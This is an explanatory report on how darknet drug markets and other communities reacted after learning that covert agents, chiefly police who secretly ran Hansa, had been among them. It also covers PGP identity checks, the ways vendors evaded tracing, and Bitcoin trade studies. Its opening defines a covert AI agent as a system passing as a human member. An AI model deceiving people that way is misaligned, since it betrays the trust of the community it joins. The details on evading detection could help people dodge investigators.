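# How online communities changed after learning covert agents were among them

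## What does it mean to find covert agents in a community?

A covert agent is a person or program that takes part in a community while hiding whom it serves or what it is, such as a police officer who lives among activists under a false name. A covert AI agent is an AI system that posts, chats or trades while passing as an ordinary human member. Exposure is the moment when a community learns that covert agents were present. Members learn that somebody deceived them, but often not how many agents there were, which of their acquaintances were agents, or whether any remain. They can usually only guess at the base rate, which is the share of members who are covert agents.

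Most well-documented cases involve police, so the evidence is mostly about people the police had reason to watch, such as drug dealers, users of encrypted phones, and political activists.

### Three situations

A planted member joins a group as an ordinary participant. In the early 1970s, the FBI informant Robert Hardy joined a group of Vietnam War opponents who raided the draft board in Camden, New Jersey. According to the sociologist Gary Marx's *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements* (1979), Hardy gave the raiders leadership, training and equipment. "I taught them everything they knew", Hardy said later. A planted member has to earn a place in the group and can become one of its most useful members.

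On a captured platform, an outside body secretly runs the market, forum or phone service that everybody uses. Dutch police ran Hansa, an online drug market, for 27 days in the summer of 2017 before closing it and revealing the operation (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018, *Lost in the Dream?*). Hansa's buyers and sellers were the same people as before, but the police had replaced its administrators.

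Outsiders can also read messages sent through a tool without posing as anyone, as French and Dutch police did in 2020 with EncroChat, a network of encrypted phones. The people in the conversations were genuine, and the company selling the phones was what its customers believed it to be.

Real operations mix these. The Dutch police switched off the encryption of personal messages on Hansa, which let them collect street addresses as buyers sent them. The FBI ran ANOM, another phone network, and also read its messages.

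### Which trust each situation damages

*Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* (Moeller, 2023), a review of 13 studies, sorts trust by its source. Trust in a known person comes from past dealings with them, while trust in a stranger has to rest on publicly visible signs such as ratings. Trust in the platform means confidence in the site's technology and rules, and in its administrators, who could rob or betray everyone on it.

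Discovering a planted member mainly damages trust in strangers, because every newcomer now looks like a possible replacement. If the agent had been around for years, members also lose trust in people they know, which is a harder loss because they thought nobody could fake a long acquaintance. According to Marx, a movement that knows it has agents in it may become less open and less democratic, it spends scarce resources on security, and some people decide not to join.

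When members learn that their platform was captured, they stop trusting it at once. They also trust strangers less, because the ratings that made strangers acceptable were kept on the captured site. An old trading partner may be the same person as before, but whoever ran the site may have identified him, arrested him and taken over his account. A tool whose messages outsiders read gives members less reason than a captured site does to doubt each other's good faith. But the outsiders now have records of everything people told each other through it, so a friend who was merely careless in writing becomes a danger.

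A community can doubt a known member enough to expel him without proof that he is an agent. Bancroft, Squirrell and colleagues describe such a case in *Producing trust among illicit actors* (2019), based on five months in 2017 observing a darknet forum for psychedelic drugs, which they call PsychForum. Its administrators came to suspect that the police might control one established seller. They concluded that he had no possible way of showing otherwise, and expelled his whole team. His good record could not help him, because an agent operating his account would have had the same record.

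### How strangers trade on a darknet market

A darknet market is a website, reached through anonymising software such as Tor, where people sell mostly illegal goods under pseudonyms. As on eBay, buyers browse listings and receive the goods by post, but they pay in cryptocurrency. Silk Road, which opened in 2011, pioneered this kind of market.

A buyer on these markets cannot inspect the goods or sue, and has to give a delivery address to someone who might be a police officer. If the parcel never comes, he cannot tell whether the seller kept the money or customs seized the drugs. Bancroft and colleagues describe sellers exploiting this uncertainty by not sending, say, one order in a hundred.

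**Pseudonyms and reputation.** An untraceable name can serve as a guarantee only if it carries a reputation, a record of past dealings that its owner loses by dropping the name. A vendor with hundreds of good reviews, for example, has a reason to keep treating buyers well.

A vendor's feedback record is less informative than it looks. Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten, whose work Moeller reviews, found that 96% of feedback messages gave the full five stars. A new vendor who gets a bad rating therefore does better to leave and return under another name than to repair the old one. Buyers also don't reliably pay more for a good reputation. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of online markets in which about 41% of the studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*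 (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) examines eight darknet markets between 2011 and 2023. Vendors with better feedback scores lasted longer, but the scores failed to predict who would disappear in the near future, so they are of little help to a buyer worried that a vendor will soon be arrested.

In practice, buyers find a vendor who delivers and stay. Duxbury and Haynie, also in Moeller's review, found that buyers rarely bought outside a circle of one to three established vendors. Some buyers leave the site for an encrypted messaging app to save the market's fee. Two users who keep trading directly, outside any market, form a stable pair and have little need for public ratings or administrators.

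PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") is an encryption program from the 1990s. Each user generates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message that only the secret key will open. The owner can also sign a text with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if a single character of the text has changed. A vendor can therefore use his key to show that he is the same person who used a certain name last year, on a site that no longer exists.

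Vendors had cryptographic keys for signing messages for years before they made much use of them. In *Open Secrecy*, Ladegaard (2020) found Silk Road users worrying about impostors as early as June 2011. A few proposed signatures, but the founder said people should tell him and he would reset the password, so users relied on the platform to guarantee identity. That guarantee ended when the FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013. In the following week, users of its surviving forum posted about 104 signed messages a day, compared with about 8 forecast from the earlier trend. Staff at a successor market, Silk Road 2, used the old keys to readmit at least 138 vendors. One of them had lost the username "Technohippy" to somebody else on the new forum. A staff member posted a message encrypted with Technohippy's old public key, and the vendor proved their identity by reading it. The vendor later earned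 at least $447,500 on the new market.

The PGP check shows only that a message's sender holds the vendor's secret key. It keeps out impostors who lack the key, but police who arrest the vendor and get into his computer can pass it as easily as he did.

Under escrow, the market holds the buyer's payment until the buyer confirms delivery, and it rules on any dispute. This stops vendors from running off with the money but lets the market's owners do so, which they sometimes do. In late 2013, the owners of a market called Sheep shut the site and left with $6 million of their users' funds, which is known as an exit scam.

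Perhaps for this reason, escrow is less popular than one would expect. Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023), in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, studied listings on AlphaBay, then a very large market, from March 2015 to January 2017 and found that offers with escrow sold less than offers that required payment in advance. They argue that a formal guarantee crowds out the goodwill between traders, but claim only suggestive evidence for this. Buyers may also have doubted the guarantor, whom nobody could hold to account.

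PsychForum did not use escrow. Its administrators told members to behave as though the police had already taken over the site, banned people who repeatedly sent unencrypted messages, and kept newcomers in a separate area until they had written 50 posts. Police who captured the forum would have found rather little to read. Escrow is still standard elsewhere. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service (2026)* reports that exploit.in, a forum where criminals sell software for disguising malware, requires deals to go through a "guarantor". The forum's moderators close the threads of vendors who break its rules and demand a deposit of $500 to $1,500 before reopening them.

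### Why the effect of exposure is hard to measure

Suppose sales drop after the police announce that they have been running a market. The users have learned that they were deceived, but they have also lost the place where they traded, and some of the people they traded with are in custody. Any of these would cut sales. Police have good reasons to do everything at once, as they did in July 2017. The Dutch police revealed their control of Hansa as they closed it, and the FBI chose the same day to announce that it had closed AlphaBay earlier that month.

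A market closure alone can change behaviour a good deal, and trade does not always fall. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite earlier measurements showing that total trade across the darknet markets grew after each of the two Silk Road closures, and other work linking the growth to press coverage, which worked as free advertising. A rush to verify identities shows anxiety, but it is a poor sign of distrust towards possible agents, because users who have to move to a new market check who they are dealing with, whatever made them move. Ladegaard found the same rush after thefts. When Sheep's owners absconded, with no police involved, signed messages on the Silk Road 2 forum rose to about 75 a day against a forecast of 31.

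A vendor who quits and one who starts again with a new name and key look the same in the data, because in both cases the old account falls silent. On the next market, the returning vendor looks like a beginner. Frightened people are the most likely to do either, so a researcher who follows only the accounts that remain recognisable follows the calmer part of the community and will probably understate the fear.

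For activist groups there is often nothing to count. Marx reports an estimate that employers' spies were a major factor in the loss of a third of American union membership between 1920 and 1929, but many other things were happening to unions in that decade. It is also hard to isolate the effect of the FBI's covert campaigns of the 1960s. The Ku Klux Klan, the Communist Party and the Black Panthers were among the groups that failed to reach their goals, and most of these groups weakened. The student and antiwar movements held their strength or grew despite what Marx calls massive efforts to damage them. Even where groups declined, he questions whether the authorities were responsible, given how many other forces act on a movement.

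A better approach is to compare two communities that suffered the same losses, only one of which also learned of a deception. Suppose closure causes a loss of C, arrests a loss of A and exposure a loss of E, and these losses add up. A market that the police closed without secretly running it then loses C + A, and one that they secretly ran first loses C + A + E, so the difference is E. Measuring each market's loss also requires an estimate of what would have happened anyway, which Ladegaard's forecasts provide.

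Two closures in the summer of 2017 came close to being such a pair. The FBI closed AlphaBay without running it first, while the Dutch police ran Hansa before closing it. Van Wegberg and Verburgh examined 220 vendors who registered on a third site, Dream Market, during July and August. The subtraction works only if C and A were about equal, and they may not have been. AlphaBay had more than 40,000 vendors and 200,000 buyers, according to the US attorney general, while Hansa was a marginal market. Hansa also closed second, when some of its users had only just fled there from AlphaBay. Still, hardly any other case allows such a comparison.

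Findings from criminal markets may not apply to other communities. Drug vendors expect police to be among them, already know how to use encryption keys and pseudonyms, and can go to prison if they trust the wrong person. Members of a hobby forum have less at stake and fewer defences, so they might react less strongly or have no idea what to do. This report covers criminal markets and phone networks first, because researchers could count what people did there. It then turns to activist groups, whose members had often known the agents in person for years. It ends with covert AI agents, where the first cases are recent and experiments have to fill many of the gaps.

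## What did users do when police revealed they had been running Hansa?

The FBI's closure of AlphaBay and the Dutch takeover of Hansa are usually known together as Operation Bayonet. After earlier closures, buyers and sellers had mostly moved to the next market, and the Dutch officers wanted to end that pattern. Marinus Boekelo, an investigator in the Dutch police's National High Tech Crime Unit, told WIRED that his team hoped to "really damage the trust" that the markets depended on. WIRED's *Operation Bayonet* also draws on an interview with the unit's head, Gert Ras. The inside story of the takeover comes almost entirely from Dutch officers, who have some reason to make it sound impressive if they want criminals to feel unsafe.

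### How the police took over Hansa

In autumn 2016 a security company found a Hansa server in a Dutch data centre that the site's owners had left visible on the open internet. Dutch police copied the servers they could reach, and one held years of chat logs with the full names of Hansa's two administrators. Both men lived in Germany, where German police were already investigating them over a site for pirated e-books. This suited the Dutch police, because an arrest for piracy would not alert anyone on Hansa.

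The market then moved to other servers, probably because the administrators had noticed the copying. The Dutch found it again in April 2017, in Lithuania, by following a bitcoin payment. Soon afterwards the FBI told them it was closing in on AlphaBay. They planned for the Dutch to take over Hansa first. The FBI would then shut AlphaBay without announcing it, so that its users would move to a market the police already controlled. Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, that the FBI wanted the closure to look like an exit scam. Users would think they were only changing markets, then learn that the police were running the new one, which Haandrikman described as "breaking the trust".

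On 20 June German police arrested Hansa's two administrators, who gave up their passwords under questioning. Three days later the site was running on servers in the Netherlands. Neither the users nor the four moderators, who settled most disputes, seem to have noticed. A team of officers had studied the administrators' old conversations and took turns impersonating them. The Dutch prosecutor Martijn Egberts told the Associated Press that mediating between angry buyers and sellers had been a lot of work (Satter and Bajak, 2017, *Sessions, Rosenstein announce international crackdown on cybercrime*). Ras thought the service had improved under the police.

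Meanwhile the officers altered the site to collect evidence. Hansa still encrypted messages for its users but now recorded the full text first, which was harder to spot than switching encryption off, according to WIRED. The site also stored users' passwords in readable form. It had always stripped hidden location data from sellers' photographs, and now it kept a copy. The police then faked a fault that deleted every photograph on the site, and when sellers uploaded them again, more than 50 gave away a location. Another 64 opened a doctored file that reported their computer's internet address.

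AlphaBay went offline on 5 July, the day Thai police arrested its alleged founder, Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian. American officials said nothing. New registrations on Hansa rose to eight times the normal rate, more than 5,000 a day. Dutch law required the officers to report every transaction to Europol, the EU's police agency. They could not keep up with about 1,000 a day, so they closed registration for ten days. *Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018) notes that other markets had done the same after a rival closed, and that the move raised no suspicion. Some people began selling their Hansa accounts on Reddit, a public discussion site. Haandrikman recalled a seller who got $40 about five minutes before registration reopened.

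On 20 July the police replaced Hansa with a seizure notice and announced that they had run it for 27 days. They had some data on 420,000 users, including at least 10,000 home addresses. The notice linked to a police page listing dealers and buyers whom officers had identified or arrested. "You can't trust dark markets anymore, because you never know who is the admin", Egberts said that day.

### Which vendors turned up on Dream Market

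With AlphaBay and Hansa gone, Dream Market became the largest darknet market, and displaced vendors were likely to move there. Van Wegberg and Verburgh had been copying its discussion forum since January 2014, including each member's registration date and whether the member was a vendor. About 20 people a day joined in the first half of 2017. From July, more than 60 a day joined, and on some days as many as 180. By September the forum had almost 20,000 users, nearly double the number in January 2017.

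The researchers took the 220 vendors who registered between 1 July and 1 September and looked each one up in Grams, a search engine that covered vendors on many darknet markets. Grams connected accounts that shared a username or a PGP key, so it could trace vendors who had kept either one. The vendor counts below are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Where the vendor had traded before | Share of the 220 | Approximate number |
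|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% | 110 |
| Hansa only | 2% | 4 |
| AlphaBay and Hansa | 8% | 18 |
| No traceable past | 40% | 88 |

The paper contradicts itself about AlphaBay, with 50% in its chart and 40% in its text. The chart is almost certainly right. Van Wegberg and Verburgh count 131 vendors with a traceable past, which is 60% of 220, and the chart's three groups add up to 60%. (WIRED relied on an earlier factsheet, van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, in *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, which covered 195 vendors up to mid-August. The 2018 paper replaces it.)

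Of the 131 traceable vendors, 66% had changed neither their name nor their key, 20% had changed only their key, 8% only their name, and 6% both. A vendor who suspects that the police hold his secret key will want a new one, but he can keep the name his customers know. Changing only the name hides very little, because anyone who looks up the key will find the old accounts. Some vendors may have done so only because their old name was taken, as Technohippy's was on Silk Road 2.

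Changing both should make a vendor untraceable, and the 6% were identified only because they made mistakes, such as registering the new key with the old key's email address. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that other vendors changed both more carefully, and that some of the 40% with no traceable past are returning vendors.

Their main evidence is the timing. AlphaBay's vendors arrived in large numbers right after 5 July and had mostly stopped coming by the last week of the month. Around 22 July, just after the announcement about Hansa, the number of vendors with no traceable past was rising while the number arriving from Hansa levelled off. Vendors also stopped arriving with a new name and an old key. If vendors had treated the end of Hansa like any other closure, recognisable Hansa names should have started to arrive then. Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that many vendors had moved from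 partly changing their identities to starting over.

Starting over under a new identity is expensive for a vendor. Van Wegberg and Verburgh compare it to a Michelin-starred restaurant moving to another city and changing its name, website and phone number. Losing a good reputation may matter less than losing regular customers, since nearly every vendor had excellent ratings. A vendor who had his best customers' private contact details could tell them his new name and might lose little business, but one who had dealt with them only through the market would have to compete for strangers again.

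### How much of this was fear?

The tiny number of vendors from Hansa is the most quoted result, but it is weaker than it looks because sources disagree about how big Hansa was. Van Wegberg and Verburgh call its presence marginal, while Europol's press release, reposted in Dissent's *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (2017), ranks it third in the world. The Dutch police called it the most popular dark market, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch police take control of dark web market, monitor thousands of deals* (2017). Officers told WIRED that it had 3,600 dealers at its height. The usual figure for AlphaBay is 40,000 vendors, which the US Drug Enforcement Administration's announcement *AlphaBay, The Largest Online 'dark Market,' Shut Down* (2017) attributes to an AlphaBay staff member.

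On those numbers, Hansa had about 9% as many vendors as AlphaBay. AlphaBay alone supplied about 110 of the newcomers to Dream Market, so at the same rate Hansa alone should have supplied about 10, but it supplied about four. Many things could explain a shortfall of about six people. Hansa's vendors had less time to move because their market closed two weeks later, and some probably had accounts on Dream Market already. The 18 vendors who had traded on both markets are evidence in the opposite direction, because all of them remained traceable even though the police had run one of their markets. Some of them, however, may have reached Dream Market before the announcement.

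The 40% with no past are a bigger group, 88 of the 220 vendors, and van Wegberg and Verburgh admit that some may be real beginners. The paper has no comparable breakdown for an ordinary month, so any estimate of how many is rough. Dream Market's forum had been gaining 20 members a day before the closures and gained somewhat more than 60 a day afterwards, so up to a third of the later arrivals would probably have come anyway. If the same holds for vendors, that is up to 70 or so of the 220. Not all of those would have been beginners, since established vendors also open accounts on new markets in ordinary times. But normal recruitment, rather than fear among experienced vendors, could still account for much of the group of 88. Press coverage may have drawn in more beginners, as it seems to have done after Silk Road.

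Normal recruitment does not explain the timing so easily. Beginners attracted by news stories should have started arriving when AlphaBay closed, or at the latest when the press reported Cazes's arrest in mid-July, but the paper describes the change as coming after the Hansa announcement. Still, the change is in the slope of a line based on a few dozen people, and the Attorney General of the United States also held a press conference about darknet markets on 20 July, which could have attracted beginners too.

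Police may have made some of the PGP key changes themselves. The Dutch police had collected Hansa passwords and tried them elsewhere. Sophos' *Dark web encryption can't save you from yourself* (2017) cites a researcher who counted up to 16 accounts on Dream Market under Dutch police control by 24 July. According to Slashdot, a technology news site, the police put their own PGP keys on the accounts they hijacked. Such an account looks the same as one whose vendor kept his name and changed his key out of caution. About 26 vendors in the study fit that description. Only hijacked accounts registered since 1 July could be among them, so the overlap is probably well below 16, but nobody has checked.

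A vendor who started over under a new name had not necessarily lost trust in other users. If his photographs on Hansa had given away his location, he had good reason to abandon his name as soon as he found out, because the police knew it. He may have trusted the administrators of Dream Market as much as ever. The vendor figures therefore mostly measure how many people thought the police could now find them, and we can't use them to judge whether exposure made people suspicious of each other.

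The study ends six weeks after the announcement, and it could not track vendors who quit or who sold only to old customers by private message. No one can repeat it, because Grams shut down in December 2017. Some vendors probably abandoned valuable identities because of Hansa, which few had needed to do after earlier closures. The number may have been anywhere from a handful to several dozen on Dream Market, and most of the vendors who can be traced changed nothing.

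### What users wrote on Reddit

Vendor accounts don't show how buyers reacted, and buyers far outnumbered vendors. In *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, Bradley and Stringhini studied posts on two Reddit forums about darknet markets, one general and one British, both of which Reddit banned in 2018. They read the July 2017 discussions that mentioned AlphaBay or Hansa and sorted the comments by theme. They split the month at 13 July, when news of Cazes's arrest and death reached the forums.

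In the first twelve days, most people did not know what had happened to AlphaBay. Nearly half of the comments that offered a theory blamed an exit scam, as the FBI had hoped. At least 164 comments described losses, more than 60% of them financial. Of the 132 comments about whether to keep trading, only 9 came from people who meant to stop, and 7 of those people planned only a break. The rest mostly discussed where to go next. Hansa was the favourite, and only three comments were against it.

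People liked Hansa because it offered multisignature payments, which require more than one party to sign, so the market's owners could not run off with the money. Users had just lost their money on AlphaBay and thought thieves had probably taken it, so they chose the market with the best protection against theft. But police controlled the site's code, and in Hansa's last month they quietly disabled multisignature payments, which let them seize about 1,200 bitcoins.

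Between 13 and 31 July the share of people who reported financial losses fell to 13%, and many more worried about what the police now knew. Some said that losing data was worse than losing money. This fits the idea that exposure frightened people in a way that an ordinary closure does not. But the second period began a week before anyone knew about Hansa, and by then people who had lost money on AlphaBay had already had a week to complain. Part of the change must come from the news that the police, not thieves, had closed AlphaBay. Bradley and Stringhini do not separate the comments from before and after 20 July, so the effect of the Hansa announcement alone is unknown.

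About 85% of the commenters who said what they would do planned to keep buying drugs online. The other 15% meant to stop or pause, about twice the share in early July, so the news did put some people off. Many of those who planned to continue said they would make only small purchases, from vendors they already trusted, and deal with them directly instead of through a market. They had lost confidence in platforms but not in particular sellers, which is roughly what one would expect after learning that police had been running the market while the vendors stayed the same.

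Buyers wanted sellers whose names they knew, just as some vendors were dropping their names. Only a vendor who could contact old customers privately could drop a name and still be familiar to them.

Many forum users also took comfort in thinking that the police would go after vendors and leave small buyers alone, or that only people who had failed to encrypt their messages were in danger. This was mostly right for buyers, because the police could not read addresses that buyers had encrypted on their own computers before pasting them into Hansa. Vendors who encrypted their messages could still be exposed by photographs they had uploaded with the location attached. Bradley and Stringhini suggest that people feel more secure when they believe they control their own safety, and that this may explain why forum users kept blaming individual mistakes. Users also argued that markets should stop offering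 to encrypt messages, because the feature had made people lazy and the police had exploited it.

Some users took comfort from Operation Hyperion, in which police in several countries wrote to, phoned or visited suspected darknet users in late 2016. Most of those people got only a warning, sometimes about purchases that were years old, and forum users had taken the operation as a sign that the police could not do much. By Bradley and Stringhini's count, weekly comments fell from 11,282 to 9,651 when Hyperion took place, but rose from 17,829 to 27,803 in the week of 13 July 2017. Thousands of private warnings caused less discussion than the closure of two markets and the police announcement that they had been running Hansa. However, many who got a warning may not have known that others had too, and people mainly talk on a forum about events they know they share.

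Talk on Reddit is a poor guide to behaviour. Nobody knows how many contributors used the markets, a tenth of the comments from the second period had been deleted before the researchers could read them, and anyone frightened enough to stop would have had good reason not to post about it. All of this would make 85% too high. But some people who announced that they were finished were probably back within weeks. One Reddit user, who wrote "Looks like I'll be sober for a while. Not trusting any markets" on the day of the announcement, may have meant to stop only temporarily.

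### The search for the next trap

The Hansa announcement also made some users distrust market recommendations on Reddit, which had previously been a reason to join. They reasoned that police must have steered people to Hansa, because it had been the most recommended alternative to AlphaBay, and that whichever market was recommended most next would also be a trap. Bradley and Stringhini think this made it hard for users to settle on any market. Dream Market was the obvious choice but unreliable, and the smaller markets had too few vendors and products.

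The argument was partly right. There is no sign that the police planted the recommendations, and they had little need to, since users had picked Hansa for its payment system and the police had made sure to take over the market first. But the conclusion holds without planting, because if the police know where displaced users will go, they have good reason to be waiting there, and popularity is then a bad sign whoever caused it. Applied consistently, this rule would exclude every market with enough sellers to be useful.

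Within a day, users had come to suspect Dream Market in particular. IBTimes UK's *Is Dream Market still online?* reports that a Reddit user called luckyduckquack had claimed, ten days before the announcement, that Hansa was part of a police operation. On 20 July the same user wrote that the police had controlled Dream Market "for some time" and would close it within a couple of weeks, once they had gathered enough users fleeing AlphaBay and Hansa. Few had listened to the first claim, but people paid attention to the second because the first had proved right. Others found an ordinary internet address in Dream Market's source code that might lead the police to its servers, and took it as supporting evidence. The Next Web's *After AlphaBay and Hansa, Dream Market reportedly also seized by police* (2017) adds that, according to several posters, the address had been there for at least nine months.

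Dream Market's defenders had little to offer in reply. The Hacker News (2017) quotes one of them: "CALM DOWN! DREAM IS WORKING FINE!" But Hansa had also worked fine under the police, and its customers had been happier with them than with the real administrators. After 20 July, good service was no longer evidence that a market was safe. Neither was a long record without trouble, because a takeover leaves the record in place. Nobody on Reddit proposed a test that could have shown whether the police were running Dream Market.

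The rumoured closure did not come, but the police really were on Dream Market, using the accounts of vendors who had reused their Hansa passwords. Users could sometimes spot them because the new PGP keys on the hijacked accounts reportedly carried the name "Dutch Police", apparently by accident. Without that mistake, a new key would not have shown that the police had taken over an account, since dozens of genuine vendors were also changing their keys that summer to protect themselves. Vendors could show that a new key was theirs by signing it with the old one, but even that signature would prove nothing if the police had the vendor's computer.

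It is unclear whether the rumours reduced Dream Market's trade. IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost* reports that Elad Ben-Meir of the security firm Cyberint thought they had probably held back its growth. Registrations on its forum tripled in those weeks, but they might have risen further without the rumours. Nicolas Christin, the Carnegie Mellon researcher, called the Hansa operation "psychological warfare" and expected a week or two of turmoil, as after earlier closures, before people moved on. Dream Market was still the leading market when it announced in March 2019 that it would close. VICE's *The World's Biggest Dark Net Market Has Shut* (2019) points out that the notice carried no PGP signature, and users again suspected the police. The Independent's *World's biggest dark web drug market claims to be closing* reports that one prominent observer told people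 to assume the site was compromised and gave Hansa as the reason.

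## How long did distrust last in criminal markets online?

Dream Market remained the leading darknet market for almost two years after the Hansa announcement, so the alarm on Reddit can't have stopped many people from buying for long. To look for slower changes, researchers have studied Bitcoin payments, which are recorded on a public ledger. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, groups the addresses that appear to belong to one person or one market. The three Bitcoin studies in this section all use its data and have Chainalysis staff among their authors, so a flaw in the grouping would affect all three. Payment records cover many years, and users can't delete them as some deleted their Reddit posts. But the records show only who paid whom and how much, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a buyer who was afraid and ordered anyway from one who had never heard of Hansa.

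### Trade came back within days

ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, studied 24 market closures between 2011 and 2019. Twelve were exit scams, nine were police raids, and in three cases the owners closed the market voluntarily. Total trade across all markets fell after each closure and then recovered. Recovery took nine days on average, and three days or less in half the cases.

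Most regular users came back almost as fast. The researchers counted returning users, people active on a given day who had also been active in the week before, and estimated how many there would have been without the closure. Five days after a market disappeared, 85% of that number were trading on another one. The missing 15% were probably small customers, since users who moved had a median of about $3,900 in total recorded trades, compared with about $390 for those who did not.

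In the first week, about two thirds of the people who moved chose the same market, usually the one with the most trade. This suggests that few people acted on the theory, popular on Reddit after Hansa, that the most recommended market was the likeliest trap. Otherwise they would have scattered instead of gathering on Dream Market.

Hansa is the only well-documented case from those years in which police secretly ran a large market for weeks before closing it. An average over 24 closures is therefore almost no use for measuring the effect of users learning that police had run a market, but it does estimate the effect of a closure alone, which is small and brief. If something stayed down for months or years after July 2017, an ordinary closure probably doesn't fully explain it. AlphaBay's closure may not have been ordinary, though, because it was the busiest market in the data.

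### Sellers who worked on several markets

One group did not recover. In *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces*, Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues (2023) examined 40 million Bitcoin transactions linked to 31 markets between June 2011 and February 2021. The ledger does not label buyers and sellers, so they classified users by behaviour. The conditions for a seller included receiving at least $100 in at least ten payments and taking in at least three times as much as they paid out. They counted everyone else as a buyer.

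From 2014 to the beginning of 2016, more than a fifth of sellers were active on two or more markets at once. That share fell to a tenth while AlphaBay dominated. After Operation Bayonet, the number of these sellers fell by 97%, and it was still low when the data ended three and a half years later. The number of buyers fell much less and soon recovered. More buyers than before used several markets at once, perhaps to avoid depending on a single site.

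It is unclear whether the number of sellers recovered, because Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues contradict themselves. In one passage, they write that the number of buyers soon returned to its old level but the number of sellers did not. In another, they write that every category of seller returned to its previous numbers except sellers on several markets. Their three categories (people who sold only on markets, only directly to other users, or in both ways) include every seller, so if all three recovered, the total must have recovered too. In their closing discussion, they say that sellers recovered more slowly than buyers, which is probably the safest reading. Direct trade between sellers, such as a small dealer buying stock from a bigger one, shrank in 2017 and 2018 and grew again in 2019 and 2020.

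Part of the 97% follows from the definition. In 2016 and 2017, most sellers who worked on several markets used AlphaBay as one of them. When it closed, someone who had sold only there and on Dream Market became a single-market seller without doing anything differently. That explains a sudden fall but not three and a half years of low numbers. Sellers with several shops had been common in 2014 and 2015, even though police closed Silk Road 2 in November 2014. The few who remained after 2017 still earned more than any other kind of seller, so there was still a financial reason to open a second shop.

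Fear of detection would explain why so few sellers used more than one market. Every extra shop gives the police another place to collect a seller's passwords and photographs, as they did on Hansa. A seller worried about this might keep to one market without distrusting his customers.

A seller who becomes more careful can vanish from the data while doing the same business as before. The researchers recognise someone on two markets only if Chainalysis has linked his payment addresses. If he began to keep a separate wallet for each market, he would look like two people. If he took payment in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides its transactions, he would not appear at all. In both cases the police would have changed his habits for years, but he would still be selling on both markets. I know of no way to tell from the Bitcoin ledger which of these happened more often.

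The study also cannot separate the effect of exposure from the effect of losing the largest market, because AlphaBay's closure and the Hansa announcement were about two weeks apart and Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues report their results by quarter or by year.

### Pairs who no longer needed a market

Many Reddit commenters had said in July 2017 that they would deal directly with vendors they already trusted. Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2021) measured direct payments between market users in *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*. Between June 2011 and January 2021, users of 40 markets paid each other $30 billion directly, about eight times the $3.8 billion they sent to the markets. The $30 billion probably overstates trade, because the payment data don't show whether a payment bought anything.

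Nadini and colleagues used a statistical model to identify which of the 7.85 million pairs kept dealing with each other. They found 137,667 stable pairs (1.7%), who exchanged $1.5 billion. People in stable pairs had been active on markets for a median of 41 days and traded $400 there, compared with one day and $56 for other users. At least 37,000 people appear to have met a stable partner on a market. These pairs traded a median of $2,212 with each other, compared with $1,379 for stable pairs who had met elsewhere.

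Across 33 market closures, casual pairs stopped trading almost at once, while stable pairs carried on much as before. Casual pairs traded ten times as much in total as stable pairs before a closure, but less than stable pairs a few weeks afterwards.

These figures also show that only a small part of the trading relationships around a market survives its closure. Suppose that the stable pairs trade 1 unit a week and the casual pairs 10. If the stable pairs continue as before and the casual pairs drop below 1 unit, total direct trade falls from 11 units to less than 2, a loss of more than 80%. Some of the casual buyers and sellers will have found new partners on the next market, so their own trading may have fallen much less.

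The result is also somewhat circular. The model classes a pair as stable because it kept trading, and it uses all ten years of data, including the months after a closure. Two people who had traded only twice, but would have continued if the market had stayed open, are classed as casual partly because they stopped. The contrast between the two groups is therefore probably sharper than it would be if the model had used only trades from before the closure.

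As in the earlier study of closures, most of these markets closed without any exposure of covert agents. A stable pair has good reason to keep trading when a market's owners run off with the money, since neither partner was responsible. After a police takeover, the partners have reason to worry, because the police may have read the messages in which they exchanged private contact details. Nobody has measured whether stable pairs that formed on Hansa lasted as long as those from other markets.

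Direct dealing did grow later. In 2020, 6,778 stable pairs had met on a market, about two and a half times as many as in 2018. The pandemic probably contributed more to this increase than anything the Dutch police did.

### What a good name was worth

Prices can show distrust that payment totals miss. The more buyers fear unfamiliar sellers, the more they should be willing to pay for a highly rated one, so a growing gap between the prices of established sellers and newcomers is a sign that buyers have become more suspicious.

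Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with uncertainty*, estimated this gap after a large market vanished without any police exposure. Its sellers had to start again elsewhere with no rating, although they were the same people selling the same goods. They cut prices by up to 9%, and prices took 12 to 13 weeks to recover. The average seller lost $4,800 in revenue. A one-standard-deviation improvement in a seller's rating raised prices by 12%, but the effect faded as sellers rebuilt their ratings.

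If Dream Market worked in the same way, vendors who dropped their names after Hansa had to accept lower prices for roughly three months. That was a real loss, but a small one for somebody who thought the police had his address. If so, a newcomer's discount in the autumn of 2017 would not have been evidence of unusual distrust. Only a discount that was larger than 9% or lasted well beyond 13 weeks could be evidence that the exposure had an effect.

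The gap between established sellers and newcomers mostly reflects fear of cheats. Ratings don't protect buyers from a police officer who has taken over a highly rated account, and a buyer who worries about that might even prefer a seller with a shorter record. If the exposure of covert agents makes people suspicious of highly rated accounts, the gap could shrink while distrust rises. A wider gap is fairly good evidence that buyers trust newcomers less, but a stable or narrower one doesn't show that distrust has eased.

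### Fake attack sites

Police have also used decoys against a market with much less experienced customers. Sites known as booters sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The attacks cost a few dollars, and the buyers are largely young people from online gaming. In December 2022 and May 2023, police in several countries seized about 60 booter web addresses. They also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered.

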